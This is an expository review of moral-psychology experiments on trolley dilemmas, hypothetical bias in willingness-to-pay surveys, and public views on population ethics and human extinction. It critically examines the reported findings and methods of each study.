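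Some change is expected even if people's views are stable, because someone who would flip either switch on its own has to pick one, and dropping saves more people. But this can't explain the whole change. In the first experiment, 75.5 per cent preferred diverting to doing nothing and only 41 per cent preferred dropping to doing nothing, so at least 34.5 per cent must rank diverting first, doing nothing second and dropping last. If people's rankings were stable, at least 34.5 per cent would divert in the combined case and at most 24.5 per cent would do nothing. Instead, 18.1 per cent diverted and 37.2 per cent did nothing.

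Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that seeing both dilemmas makes people look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "don't harm anyone" are easy to state. It is harder to put into words the principle that would justify diverting but not dropping, which is that one may cause a death as a side effect but not use it as a means. However, unlike in the separate dilemma, diverting in the combined case also means leaving five people to die on the other track, which could be a good reason to reconsider.

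Participants who chose to do nothing had to choose again as if that option were unavailable. Most then chose to drop the man, even though this was the more intentional harm (19 of the 30 in the "would" sample and 18 of the 32 in the "should" sample).

A third experiment asked 330 people how moral it would be to flip each switch, without offering the option of doing nothing. When people saw the dilemmas separately, they gave diverting an average of 6.0 on a ten-point scale and dropping 5.0. When they saw both together, they rated dropping as more moral, but only by an average of 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. The average judgment reversed weakly, but the rating scale changed along with the number of dilemmas people saw.

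### Saying and paying

In all the experiments on policies and dilemmas so far, people's answers cost them no money. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Similar doubts apply to answers about imagined harm, but payment is easier to check because researchers can collect the money.

The bias seems to be larger for moral goods. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012), in *Self-image and valuation of moral goods*, asked people to make choices involving either contributions to a World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) project or a restaurant voucher. Hypothetical choices implied a higher value for the WWF contribution than choices with real money did, but there was no such gap for the voucher. Their explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so without spending any money.

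An earlier experiment supports the explanation. In *Self Image and Choice Experiments*, Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman (2003) had people make the same choices about two WWF campaigns under three conditions. People valued contributions most when the choices were hypothetical, less when they made real choices after hypothetical ones, and least when their first choices were real. The middle result suggests that people who have just described themselves as generous will give up some money to stay consistent with that description.

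A voucher is a private good, whereas conservation benefits everyone, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of morality. Real payments may not reveal people's ordinary behaviour either, since Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found signs that people valued the contribution more in the experiment than they would outside it, even with real money. The form of the transaction also matters when the money is real. Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap Revisited*, report evidence that people demand more to give up a contribution to a good cause than they would pay to make one, and connect the difference to emotions and moral perceptions.

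One proposed remedy for hypothetical bias is cheap talk, a script that tells respondents about the bias and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tested it on 651 Dutch adults choosing between organ transplant policies. The policies differed in how many of 2,000 patients would die waiting, in patients' quality of life after a transplant, and in how much everyone's monthly health premium would rise. One group read no script, a second read the script, and a third read it and answered a follow-up question about it.

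Without the script, people's choices implied that they would pay 3.72 euros a month for every 100 deaths avoided. The script lowered this by 0.93 euros, and the script with the question lowered it by 1.33. The amount they would pay for better quality of life, 21 euros a month, hardly changed.

Smeele and colleagues also estimated what people would pay to avoid a "taboo trade-off", meaning a policy that saves money by sacrificing patients' lives or health. Without the script, religious respondents would pay 6.69 euros a month more than non-religious ones to avoid it, and with the script this gap disappeared. With the script alone, the figure for religious respondents fell from 3.79 to −0.57 euros, but the model also implies that the figure for non-religious respondents rose from −2.90 to about 1.37, nearly as large a change. These estimates don't support Smeele and colleagues' explanation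 that the script made religious respondents think more about cost and left the others largely unaffected. A script that corrects exaggeration would also not be expected to raise either group's figure.

The study shows that a few sentences of instruction can change the amount of money people appear willing to exchange for a life by a quarter or more. Because it had no real payments, as Smeele and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish whether the script made answers more accurate.

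### Constructed preferences or noisy measurements

Many psychologists conclude from results like these that people construct preferences while answering. On this view, someone may have no settled preference between the two road-safety programmes until a question prompts them to work one out, and different questions prompt different methods. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students described his answers this way, saying that he used "two different models" for pricing and choosing and that he wouldn't change them.

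Alternatively, people may have stable preferences that surveys measure with error. Error must explain some reversals, since anyone who likes two bets about equally will sometimes contradict themselves. But near-indifference can't be the main cause, because students who contradicted themselves reported preferences as strong as those of students who didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could explain the whole pattern. Suppose that the safe bet is truly preferred with probability *p*, and that people misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the four shares in the table of bets, reading across the rows. The error rates then cancel out:

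$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The first experiment gave a value of about 0.29 for *p*(1 − *p*), which is impossible because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The model comes closest to the data when *p* is one half, but reversals in the two directions should then be equally common. In the first experiment they were 42.5 and 3.1 per cent.

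This rules out simple noise, but errors might be lopsided. A careless seller is unlikely to ask more than 4 dollars for a bet that pays at most 4, but can easily ask too much for one that pays 16. Careless pricing would then produce mostly the kind of reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, even if everyone had stable preferences.

Repeating the questions helps to distinguish carelessness from a consistent difference between choosing and pricing. In an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safe bet over a risky one three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points every time, but the risky one at 500, 650 and then 550. That looks more like two consistent ways of answering than carelessness, although the experimenter reminded students of their earlier answers before the third round.

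Even if people answer each type of question consistently, they may have one true ranking that pricing distorts predictably, or they may have no ranking apart from the task. How people react when they notice the conflict offers a clue. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose choices and prices had conflicted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more only after hearing how an experimenter could exploit them by selling them the risky bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, buying that back at their low price and starting again. The other two refused to change anything. Most of the students apparently wanted to be consistent, but the interviewers pressed harder when anyone resisted, so some may have just given in.

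A better test would have the same people choose between, match and rate the same outcomes, doing each task several times without being reminded of their earlier answers. If the problem is random error, averaging each person's answers should bring the tasks into agreement. If one task has a predictable bias, researchers could estimate it on some outcomes and correct for it on others, and the corrected ranking should predict what people do when the consequences are real. If people construct their preferences as they answer, the correction should fail when irrelevant features of the task change, and people who reflect on the conflict should settle on different rankings depending on which question came first. The road-safety and trolley experiments can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because each person saw the options in only one way.

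## Surveys on population size, happiness and extinction

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It suits outside-view questions because it compares whole world-states, and most of the people in them are imaginary. But the same issues also arise in choices that people have to make, as when parents decide whether to have a child or governments decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes.

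On the total view, the better world has the larger sum of happiness minus suffering, while on the average view it has more happiness per person. The two views agree when both worlds have the same number of people, but can disagree when the numbers differ.

| | People | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small world | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Huge world | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion | 1 |

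On the total view, the huge world is better. More generally, however happy a population is, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it but has the awkward implication that a world of ten people in agony improves when an eleventh joins them in slightly milder agony.

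Other philosophers doubt that creating a happy person makes the world better. Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," and the second half became known as the intuition of neutrality. Few people are neutral about creating someone miserable, though. The asymmetry is the view that a possible child's misery counts against creating the child, but their happiness doesn't count in favour. Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry in 1981, stated it as a claim about reasons for acting. Others state it as a claim about which worlds are better, so a survey could find support for one version and not the other.

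### How many happy people it takes

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 people to find out which worlds they think are better. In the first, respondents imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy (as if falling in love) and the rest extremely unhappy (as if being tortured). The researchers asked "what percentage of happy and unhappy people would there have to be" for the respondent to think the world "overall positive rather than negative". They explained that a positive world is one it would be better to have than not to have.

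The average answer was 75.6 per cent happy people, or about three for each unhappy one. A second group answered the same question about the share of each person's life spent happy, and their average was 75.0 per cent.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the next two experiments tried to make the happiness and suffering equally intense. One used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, on which "mild" meant +1 or −1. The other required respondents to accept that the people in the world would consider an hour of the happiness to exactly cancel out an hour of the suffering.

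| Happiness and suffering | Happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love, torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme, extreme | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild, extreme | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme, mild | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild, mild | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild, mild, exactly equal | 61.8% | 1.6 |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness.

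The fourth row is hard to reconcile with that reading. If scores on the stated scale are simply added up, one person at +100 outweighs nearly a hundred people at −1, yet respondents still wanted 62 per cent of the population to be happy. Many may have applied a simpler rule, such as that a clear majority should be happy, instead of weighing the amount of happiness against the amount of suffering.

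The averages also obscure a division among respondents. When the intensities were equal, the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of respondents answered 50 or 51. These people gave suffering no extra weight, and the other respondents' answers raised the average.

The direction of the question may matter too. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of these experiments in 2025. According to Reinstein, who managed them, one evaluator, the economist Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what percentages would make the world negative overall. Someone might want the same margin before calling a world good or bad. They would then answer 62 per cent happy to the original question and 62 per cent unhappy to Bruers's, while treating happiness and suffering alike.

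### Pressing a button

People demand far more happiness when they have to act. In Rozin and Royzman's pilot study, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would trade one person's minute of pain for someone else's ten minutes of pleasure. Caviola and colleagues report that when participants named the smallest number of minutes that would change their minds, nobody named fewer than 800. In another version, each minute of pleasure went to a different person, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

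That is far from three to one, but the button differs from the survey in much more than framing. It hurts a stranger who already exists and gets nothing in return, whereas the survey describes a world without saying how anyone came to suffer in it. The button also involves minutes rather than whole lives, and 14 people are too few for a precise estimate.

Caviola and colleagues made a closer comparison in a pilot with 172 people, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* also describes. One question described a button that would create a new world containing ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. Respondents said how many happy people it would take for them to press it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each suffering one.

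Comparing a median with a mean could explain only a small part of the gap between 100 and 3. A median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean. In the survey of worlds, the mean was 75.6 per cent and the standard deviation was 17.0, so the median can't have been above 92.6 per cent, or 12.5 happy people for each unhappy one.

The answer format is a more serious alternative explanation for the difference than framing's other rivals. A percentage has to fall between 0 and 100, so someone who wants a ratio of a hundred to one has to write 99. With a blank space for a number of people, 1,000 is as easy to write as 20. The descriptions of happiness also differed, since being "generally happy" isn't the same as feeling as if one were falling in love. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that such effects could explain part of the difference, and they found in other preliminary work that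 the ratio can depend heavily on wording. A cleaner test would keep the ten sufferers and the blank space, and ask half the respondents how many happy people would make the world better than no world.

A small survey, which the Center for Reducing Suffering also cites, asked 99 people whether they themselves would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years of life. About 45 per cent said that no number of years would be enough. The same person would suffer and benefit, so an objection to hurting one person for another's sake can't explain the refusals.

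Caviola and colleagues also compared people's judgments about their own lives with their judgments about the world. In their first experiment, they asked respondents whether they would relive the worst day of their life in order to relive the happiest. Less willing respondents tended to require more happy people in the imagined world, and the researchers infer that people's attitudes to their own happiness and suffering affect how they judge populations. But the correlation was only −0.11, so willingness to relive both days accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in judgments of the world. The true link could be stronger, because one person's worst day may be much worse than another's.

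### Adding one person

People seem to weigh suffering differently when asked about a single new person. Caviola and colleagues had respondents imagine a world and then add someone at +100, 0 or −100 on the happiness scale. Respondents rated "how much better or worse would this world (containing this additional person) be" from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

| People already there, all at 0 | Add a happy person | Add a neutral person | Add an unhappy person |
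|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| None | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, respondents rated adding happy people about as far above the midpoint as they rated adding unhappy people below it. This goes against both neutrality about creating happy people and the asymmetry. In the experiment with the empty and full worlds, respondents could say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2 per cent did.

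Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from its final state, which would explain why suffering weighed more in the earlier experiments. The rating scale is another possible explanation. Someone who thinks suffering counts twice as much as happiness might still answer "slightly better" when one happy person joins a million people and "slightly worse" when one unhappy person does. Equal ratings are therefore weaker evidence of equal weights than answers given as numbers of people would be.

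People also seem to reject neutrality less strongly when the question is worded differently. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked a question closer to a real decision. Respondents read about a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to conceive another. Respondents then judged whether each of several facts should count morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. These facts included that the child would have an especially good and happy life, that the child would have an especially bad one, that the child would be talented at sports, and that an inheritance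 would make the family rich.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought both the good life and the bad life mattered. About 15 per cent counted only the bad life, which fits the strict asymmetry. In a different sample, which used a nine-point scale, 78 per cent said a good life was at least some reason to have the child.

In a further experiment, Spears told each respondent that the child's life would be at a particular step on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The higher the step, the more often respondents counted the child's life as a reason to have the child. This trend was weaker than the corresponding one for reasons against, which is consistent with a milder asymmetry in which happiness counts for less than suffering.

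Some of the support for the strict asymmetry depended on the order of the questions. People who considered the bad life first were more likely to count the good life too. This happened mainly among people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Spears thinks the asymmetry is intuitively appealing, but that some people overcome this appeal when they compare the two cases.

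Spears's respondents were still observers, because they judged reasons that applied to someone else. But unlike the ratings of worlds, the survey asked what someone has reason to do (a deontic judgment) rather than how good a world is (an axiological one). It also replaced an abstract person with a child in a family and offered different answers. The child's effect on the family might have influenced respondents, but in a follow-up experiment, telling them that everyone else would be just as well off either way made no difference. Most people therefore see something good about creating a happy life when asked either of these quite different questions.

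Having a reason to do something doesn't make it an obligation. Caviola and colleagues point out that people may think it wrong to create a miserable person but optional to create a happy one. Neither survey tested whether people hold this view, and neither asked respondents to imagine being the parents, who have the most at stake.

### Larger or happier populations

The remaining experiments by Caviola and colleagues compared the total and average views. In one, respondents chose between two civilisations that differed only in size. Respondents were told that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortages. In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation and 7 for the larger.

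| | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| All neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| All unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

On a strict average view, every number would be 4. Participants preferred fewer unhappy people at every population size, and more happy people until populations reached the billions. Caviola and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry that grows with population size. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which advocates focusing on preventing suffering, expects the asymmetry to persist and perhaps grow in populations large enough to settle space.

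There is reason for doubt in the middle row, where preferences for larger neutral populations fell almost as steeply as preferences for larger happy ones. People seem to dislike very large populations regardless of how happy the people in them are. Measured relative to the neutral row, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 to 0.23 points, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 to 1.16. Respondents still give more weight to suffering than to happiness, but the gap doesn't widen. Several wrote that they worried about crowding despite the instructions.

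Worries about crowding may also have affected answers in Spears's *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017). In some of its studies, people chose between smaller, richer populations and larger, poorer ones, and were more likely to choose a population when its size was increased. In another, people ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" with bad, good or excellent lives. Only 46 per cent ranked more excellent lives above fewer, and 35 per cent did so for good lives, while 69 per cent ranked fewer bad lives above more. Both the choices and the rankings compared populations from outside, so the framing can't explain why the results differ. The studies differed in whether people chose or ranked, whether the populations were described by income or quality of life, and how precisely the numbers were stated.

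When Caviola and colleagues held total happiness constant, people strongly preferred the higher average, choosing 4,000 people at +60 over 6,000 at +40. When one population had the higher total and the other had the higher average, the choice depended on how far apart the averages were. People preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 at +100, as the total view implies. But they preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a population at +50, even when it had a billion people.

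In the last experiment, some respondents compared two civilisations of suffering people. One had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the other had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 who suffered less. Respondents read, "If only one civilization could come into existence, which one would be better?" Others answered the same question about happy people. Half of each group were told to follow their gut reaction and half to think long and hard. Below, 1 is the answer that fits the average view and 7 is the answer that fits the total view.

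| Level of the extra people | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| ±50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| ±90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Every figure for the unhappy civilisations is below 4, so on average people preferred the world with twice as many sufferers, even when the extra thousand were at −90. Reflection moved answers toward the total view overall, but it didn't reverse this preference, and its effect on the unhappy cases alone wasn't statistically significant.

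Yet the same respondents rejected the idea when asked about it in general terms. When asked whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average, they said it was bad. Of those who judged unhappy civilisations, 35 per cent gave the total view's answer to the general question and the average view's answer to the specific one.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people see the civilisations as two separate wholes and don't think of anyone as being added. They also suggest that people may replace the question about a population with an easier one about a single life, such as their own. A respondent who wonders which civilisation they would rather be born into will give the same answer as the average view. With the extra people at −10, a random member of the larger civilisation can expect −55, while a member of the smaller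 one is certain of −100. People can therefore answer an outside-view question by imagining themselves inside one of the civilisations.

*Concrete Over Abstract*, a 2022 experiment by Philipp Schönegger and Ben Grodeck with 543 participants, tested how people resolve conflicts between their principles about populations and their judgments of particular cases. Participants gave up the principles more readily than the judgments. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, people shifted toward the total view when told to think hard. That instruction didn't confront them with a contradiction, so they might have reached a different view if they had to make all their answers consistent.

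### Deciding whether a group exists

In Allanson and Robson's *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (2024), 115 British participants took the role of a decision-maker dividing a health budget between two groups of people. In 12 of the 22 rounds, the second group existed only if the participant ticked a box to create it. Its members started with a health level of 0, and any resources they received came out of the first group's share.

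Participants created the second group in 769 of 1,380 decisions, or 56 per cent. Six people never created it and 19 always did. Allanson and Robson then estimated the values that best explained each person's choices, using the formula

$$W = N^{\beta}(h - \tau)$$

Here *N* is the number of people and *h* is their typical health, adjusted downward for inequality. The threshold τ is the level that *h* must exceed for a population to count as good. A person with a β of 1 maximises total welfare, and a person with a β of 0 maximises average welfare. Among the 79 people who understood the task and whose choices fitted the model well enough, 63.3 per cent maximised total welfare, 21.5 per cent maximised average welfare, and the rest maximised a mixture of the two.

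"Total welfare" means something different here than it does in the total view, so the apparently much greater support for it is not directly comparable with what Caviola and colleagues found. Most participants cared so much about inequality that *h* is close to the health of the worst-off person. Take three people with health levels of 40, 50 and 60. At the median participant's aversion to inequality, *h* is about 41.5, so with β at 1 and no threshold, total welfare is about 124. Adding a fourth person at 10 raises total health from 150 to 160, but *h* falls to about 10.5 and total welfare to 42. The model predicts that none of the 79 participants would most prefer the larger population, although it would be better on Parfit's total view, provided all four lives were worth living.

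Other differences make it hard to attribute the result to the role. The health scale runs from the worst imaginable health to the best, so it has no point below which a life is not worth living. Creating people also takes resources from others, which makes fairness relevant. The screen displayed total, average and minimum health throughout. In the experiment where Caviola and colleagues kept the totals equal, only 47 per cent of respondents recognised this, so displaying the total could by itself make people give it more weight.

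The published version, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), emphasises how much participants differed from one another. In a questionnaire, Allanson and Robson also asked for the minimum health someone would need for the participant to bring them into existence, and the average answer was 48. The thresholds estimated from participants' decisions were much lower. Of the 79 people, 46 per cent had a threshold of zero, and the others averaged 19. The correlation between stated and estimated thresholds among those 79 was only about 0.12. Both measures concern whether to create people, so a person's answers can differ between response tasks even when their role stays the same.

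### What the critics doubt

The second evaluator for The Unjournal, an anonymous economist, questioned whether such surveys measure moral views. Reinstein quotes the evaluator's objection that respondents have no experience of choosing between populations and no reward for answering carefully. They might be reporting what seems socially appropriate, or answering at random when a question forces them to think in utilitarian terms. The evaluator accepts that this problem doesn't undermine comparisons between randomly assigned groups. The evidence for the effect of telling people to reflect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people require a particular ratio of happiness to suffering.

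Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on the choice set, meaning the options available. Consider three worlds:

- A has 1,000 people at +100.
- B has the same 1,000 people at +100 and another 1,000 at +10.
- C has the same 2,000 people as B, all at +60.

Someone might think B is at least as good as A when those are the only options, since the extra people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off. If C is also possible, B may look unfair, because the extra people could have had far better lives. The person might then prefer A to B, although neither world has changed.

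If a person's ordering of worlds A and B depends on whether C is available, no single ranking of worlds can reproduce all of their answers, however many pairwise comparisons it is built from. Spears notes that leading philosophical defences of the asymmetry accept this kind of dependence. A person making a decision always has a particular set of options, but survey respondents who are shown two worlds have to guess whether there could have been others. Bruers proposes testing whether people still prefer one population to another when a third becomes available and they learn what their principles imply.

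### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Human extinction raises, on the largest scale, the question of how much possible people matter. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

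Schubert and colleagues adapted the comparison to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Respondents ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, usually around 80 to 90 per cent of respondents, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. Choosing the second difference counts as finding extinction uniquely bad. The table gives the share who did so in each sample.

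| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures in the first row partly to people's focus on the victims. In a world of 8 billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so people who focus on those deaths will find the first difference four times as large as the second. They will find the second larger if they think about humanity's future, because extinction would also prevent the lives that could still be lived, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively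 puts at 10<sup>16</sup>.

Both people rank the three worlds in the same order, but they disagree about the sizes of the gaps, which affects the policies they should choose. Suppose a government can either prevent a catastrophe that would kill 80 per cent of humanity or make an equally likely extinction event survivable for a fifth of humanity. The first person should choose to prevent the catastrophe, while the second should choose to make the extinction event survivable.

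The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to make people focus less on the victims. In Britain, both raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. The zebra version is hard to interpret because it changes more than sympathy for the victims. People may value an animal species for its own sake while caring less about each animal. If so, the loss of the last fifth would matter more to them regardless of how much they focused on the dying animals.

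The reminder gives better evidence about attention. It told respondents to consider the long term and stated that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. Most people could have worked this out from the basic version, yet the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The utopia version changed the facts of the scenario. It made the future extraordinarily good and guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which the basic version left open. The increase from 50 to 77 per cent in Britain may therefore reflect the certainty of recovery as well as the quality of the future.

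Respondents belong to the population at risk in all the human versions, so none of these is a pure outside-view question. A catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people would probably kill the respondent, and extinction certainly would. Most of the personal loss therefore comes in the first difference, which most respondents found greater. The zebra version removes this personal stake but also changes the species. Describing the same three outcomes for humans on a distant planet would remove the stake without changing the species, and would help show how much of the answer comes from sympathy for strangers and how much from fear for oneself.

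## Sacrificial dilemmas, imagined and real

In a survey about population size, respondents can compare two worlds without knowing how either came about. In a sacrificial dilemma, fewer people die only if someone harms one person to save several.

In both the switch case and the footbridge case, killing one person saves five. *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017) describes how people tend to endorse flicking the switch to divert the trolley but refuse to push a man in front of it.

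A researcher can ask four questions about either case:

- Which outcome is better?
- Is the act acceptable?
- Would you do it?
- What do you do when the harm is real?

Of the four questions, the first takes the outside view and the last is fully embedded. Experimenters have usually compared two at a time, so tracing how people's judgments change from the first to the last requires combining studies with different victims and harms.

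Psychologists often call people who would sacrifice one person to save several "utilitarian". Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that the label is misleading because most people reach this answer through commonsense moral ideas rather than a utilitarian outlook. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* adds that sorting answers into "utilitarian" and "deontological" takes one theory of moral thinking for granted. These objections concern people's reasons, so they don't affect a count of how many would make the sacrifice.

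### Preferring an outcome and rejecting the act

People can judge two acts differently even when the same number of people die. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, review several experiments of this kind. In one by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, a missile is heading for a large airliner. A commander can put a small plane in the missile's path, or tell the airliner to turn, in which case the missile will hit a small plane behind it. Either way, the airliner survives and a small plane is lost, but people preferred telling the airliner to turn.

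In an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Baron, many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many children as the disease. They objected much less when the vaccine would kill the same number of children but only ones already vulnerable to the disease.

Baron and Goodwin asked people directly about outcomes in two experiments, each with 100 members of a mostly American internet panel. After each story, participants answered separate questions about what someone should do, which outcome was better and whether a moral rule favoured either option. The question about outcomes included the instruction "Consider the outcome alone, not how it came to happen." In one story, a train driver sees a fallen tree on the track, and the law requires an immediate stop.

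In half the cases in the first experiment, Baron and Goodwin intended the rule to favour one option and the outcome to favour the other. But in 644 of the 1,000 answers to these cases, respondents said the rule and the better outcome favoured the same option, and in 94 per cent of those answers it was the option they had just chosen. In the second experiment, the correlation between a respondent's judgments of rules and outcomes averaged about 0.37, whereas it would have been −1 for someone who saw every conflict as intended.

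Baron and Goodwin call one likely cause "belief overkill", in which people convince themselves that every consideration supports their choice. Someone who decides that a killing is wrong may then also decide that it would do no good. People might instead have disagreed about the outcome first and based their choice on that. Some respondents were careless, since faster ones departed from the intended answers more often. Others were confused, including one who asked for an example of a moral principle that didn't refer to outcomes.

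Because the question about what to do always came first, the experiments can't separate these explanations. But they do give researchers a reason not to ask for an outside-view ranking right after a moral choice. People in a separate group who only compared the outcomes would have no choice to justify.

The results also cast doubt on attempts to infer people's reasons from their choices alone. Baron and Goodwin were responding to a model by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, which estimates how much people's choices depend on consequences, moral norms and a preference for inaction. The model relies partly on people choosing an option that both norms and consequences oppose. In the two stories that Baron and Goodwin borrowed from Gawronski's team, between 26 and 40 per cent of respondents appeared to do this. The figure fell to between 4 and 9 per cent when Baron and Goodwin used respondents'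 own views of the norms and consequences. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, have since built a version of the model that also uses participants' reflective attitudes, elicited through an argumentative task.

### Imagining the act from outside

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, offer an explanation of why people condemn an act that would save lives. They distinguish an aversion to suffering from an aversion to performing certain acts, even harmless ones. They measured the first by asking how upset people would be to see someone step on broken glass, and the second by asking about stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. They compared the answers with how wrong people thought it was to kill one person to save several. A higher correlation in the table means that the aversion better predicted condemnation.

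| | Participants | Aversion to acts | Aversion to suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in one session | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dilemmas judged two to three years earlier | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Aversion questions hidden among others | 73 in each group | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Aversion to suffering predicted condemnation well only when people answered all the questions together and could easily see the connection. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this may be specific to sacrificial dilemmas. People who hate suffering have a reason to spare the one person and a reason to save the others, and these reasons may cancel out.

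A further experiment therefore had only one victim, a terminally ill man who asks someone to kill him. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill him by each of 23 methods, such as a pill, a pillow or a gun. A second group rated how much each method would make him suffer. A third imagined acting out the killings in a film, with no danger to anyone, and rated how much that would upset them. The suffering and acting ratings predicted wrongness about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.66, and were almost unrelated to each other. Together they accounted for 79 per cent of the differences in wrongness between methods.

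In that experiment, the people judging wrongness were observers, since someone else would do the killing. Miller and colleagues suggest that observers judge an act partly by imagining how it would feel to perform it. If so, a question about a third person's act is partly embedded. Only a question that doesn't mention an act, such as whether one death is better than five, would avoid this.

Neither Miller and colleagues nor Baron and Goodwin asked which outcome people would hope for if nobody had to act. A researcher could ask this about Muñoz's version of the footbridge case, in which the wind might blow the man off the bridge. If most people hoped the wind would blow him off but still refused to push him, they would be judging the outcome separately from the act. If they hoped he would stay on the bridge, they would be objecting to more than the pushing.

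### What is acceptable and what people say they would do

In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy and colleagues gave 240 students 24 dilemmas. Nine were ordinary decisions, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price. The other 15 were moral, and most involved harming one person to help several. After each dilemma, students answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to...?" and then to "Would you...?"

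On average, students gave the same answers to both questions about ordinary decisions. In the moral dilemmas, they judged the sacrifice acceptable 43 per cent of the time but said they would make it 51 per cent of the time. Some therefore predicted that they would do something they had just called unacceptable.

The direction of the gap depended on who would be harmed. Four groups of 30 students read versions that differed only in how close the student was to the potential victim.

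| Potential victim | Acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| Second-degree relative, such as a cousin | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

(The captions of two tables in the paper appear to be swapped, but the version labels show that these figures are for closeness.) The gaps for strangers and immediate family were statistically significant and ran in opposite directions, while those for second-degree relatives and friends could easily be due to chance.

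In the other four groups, the victim was always a stranger, and the number of people saved varied. As that number rose from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands, the share of sacrifices that students judged acceptable rose from 35 to 50 per cent, and the share they said they would make rose from 47 to 63 per cent. Tassy and colleagues state in their abstract that the number saved had no influence, but their results show a significant effect of the same size on both answers.

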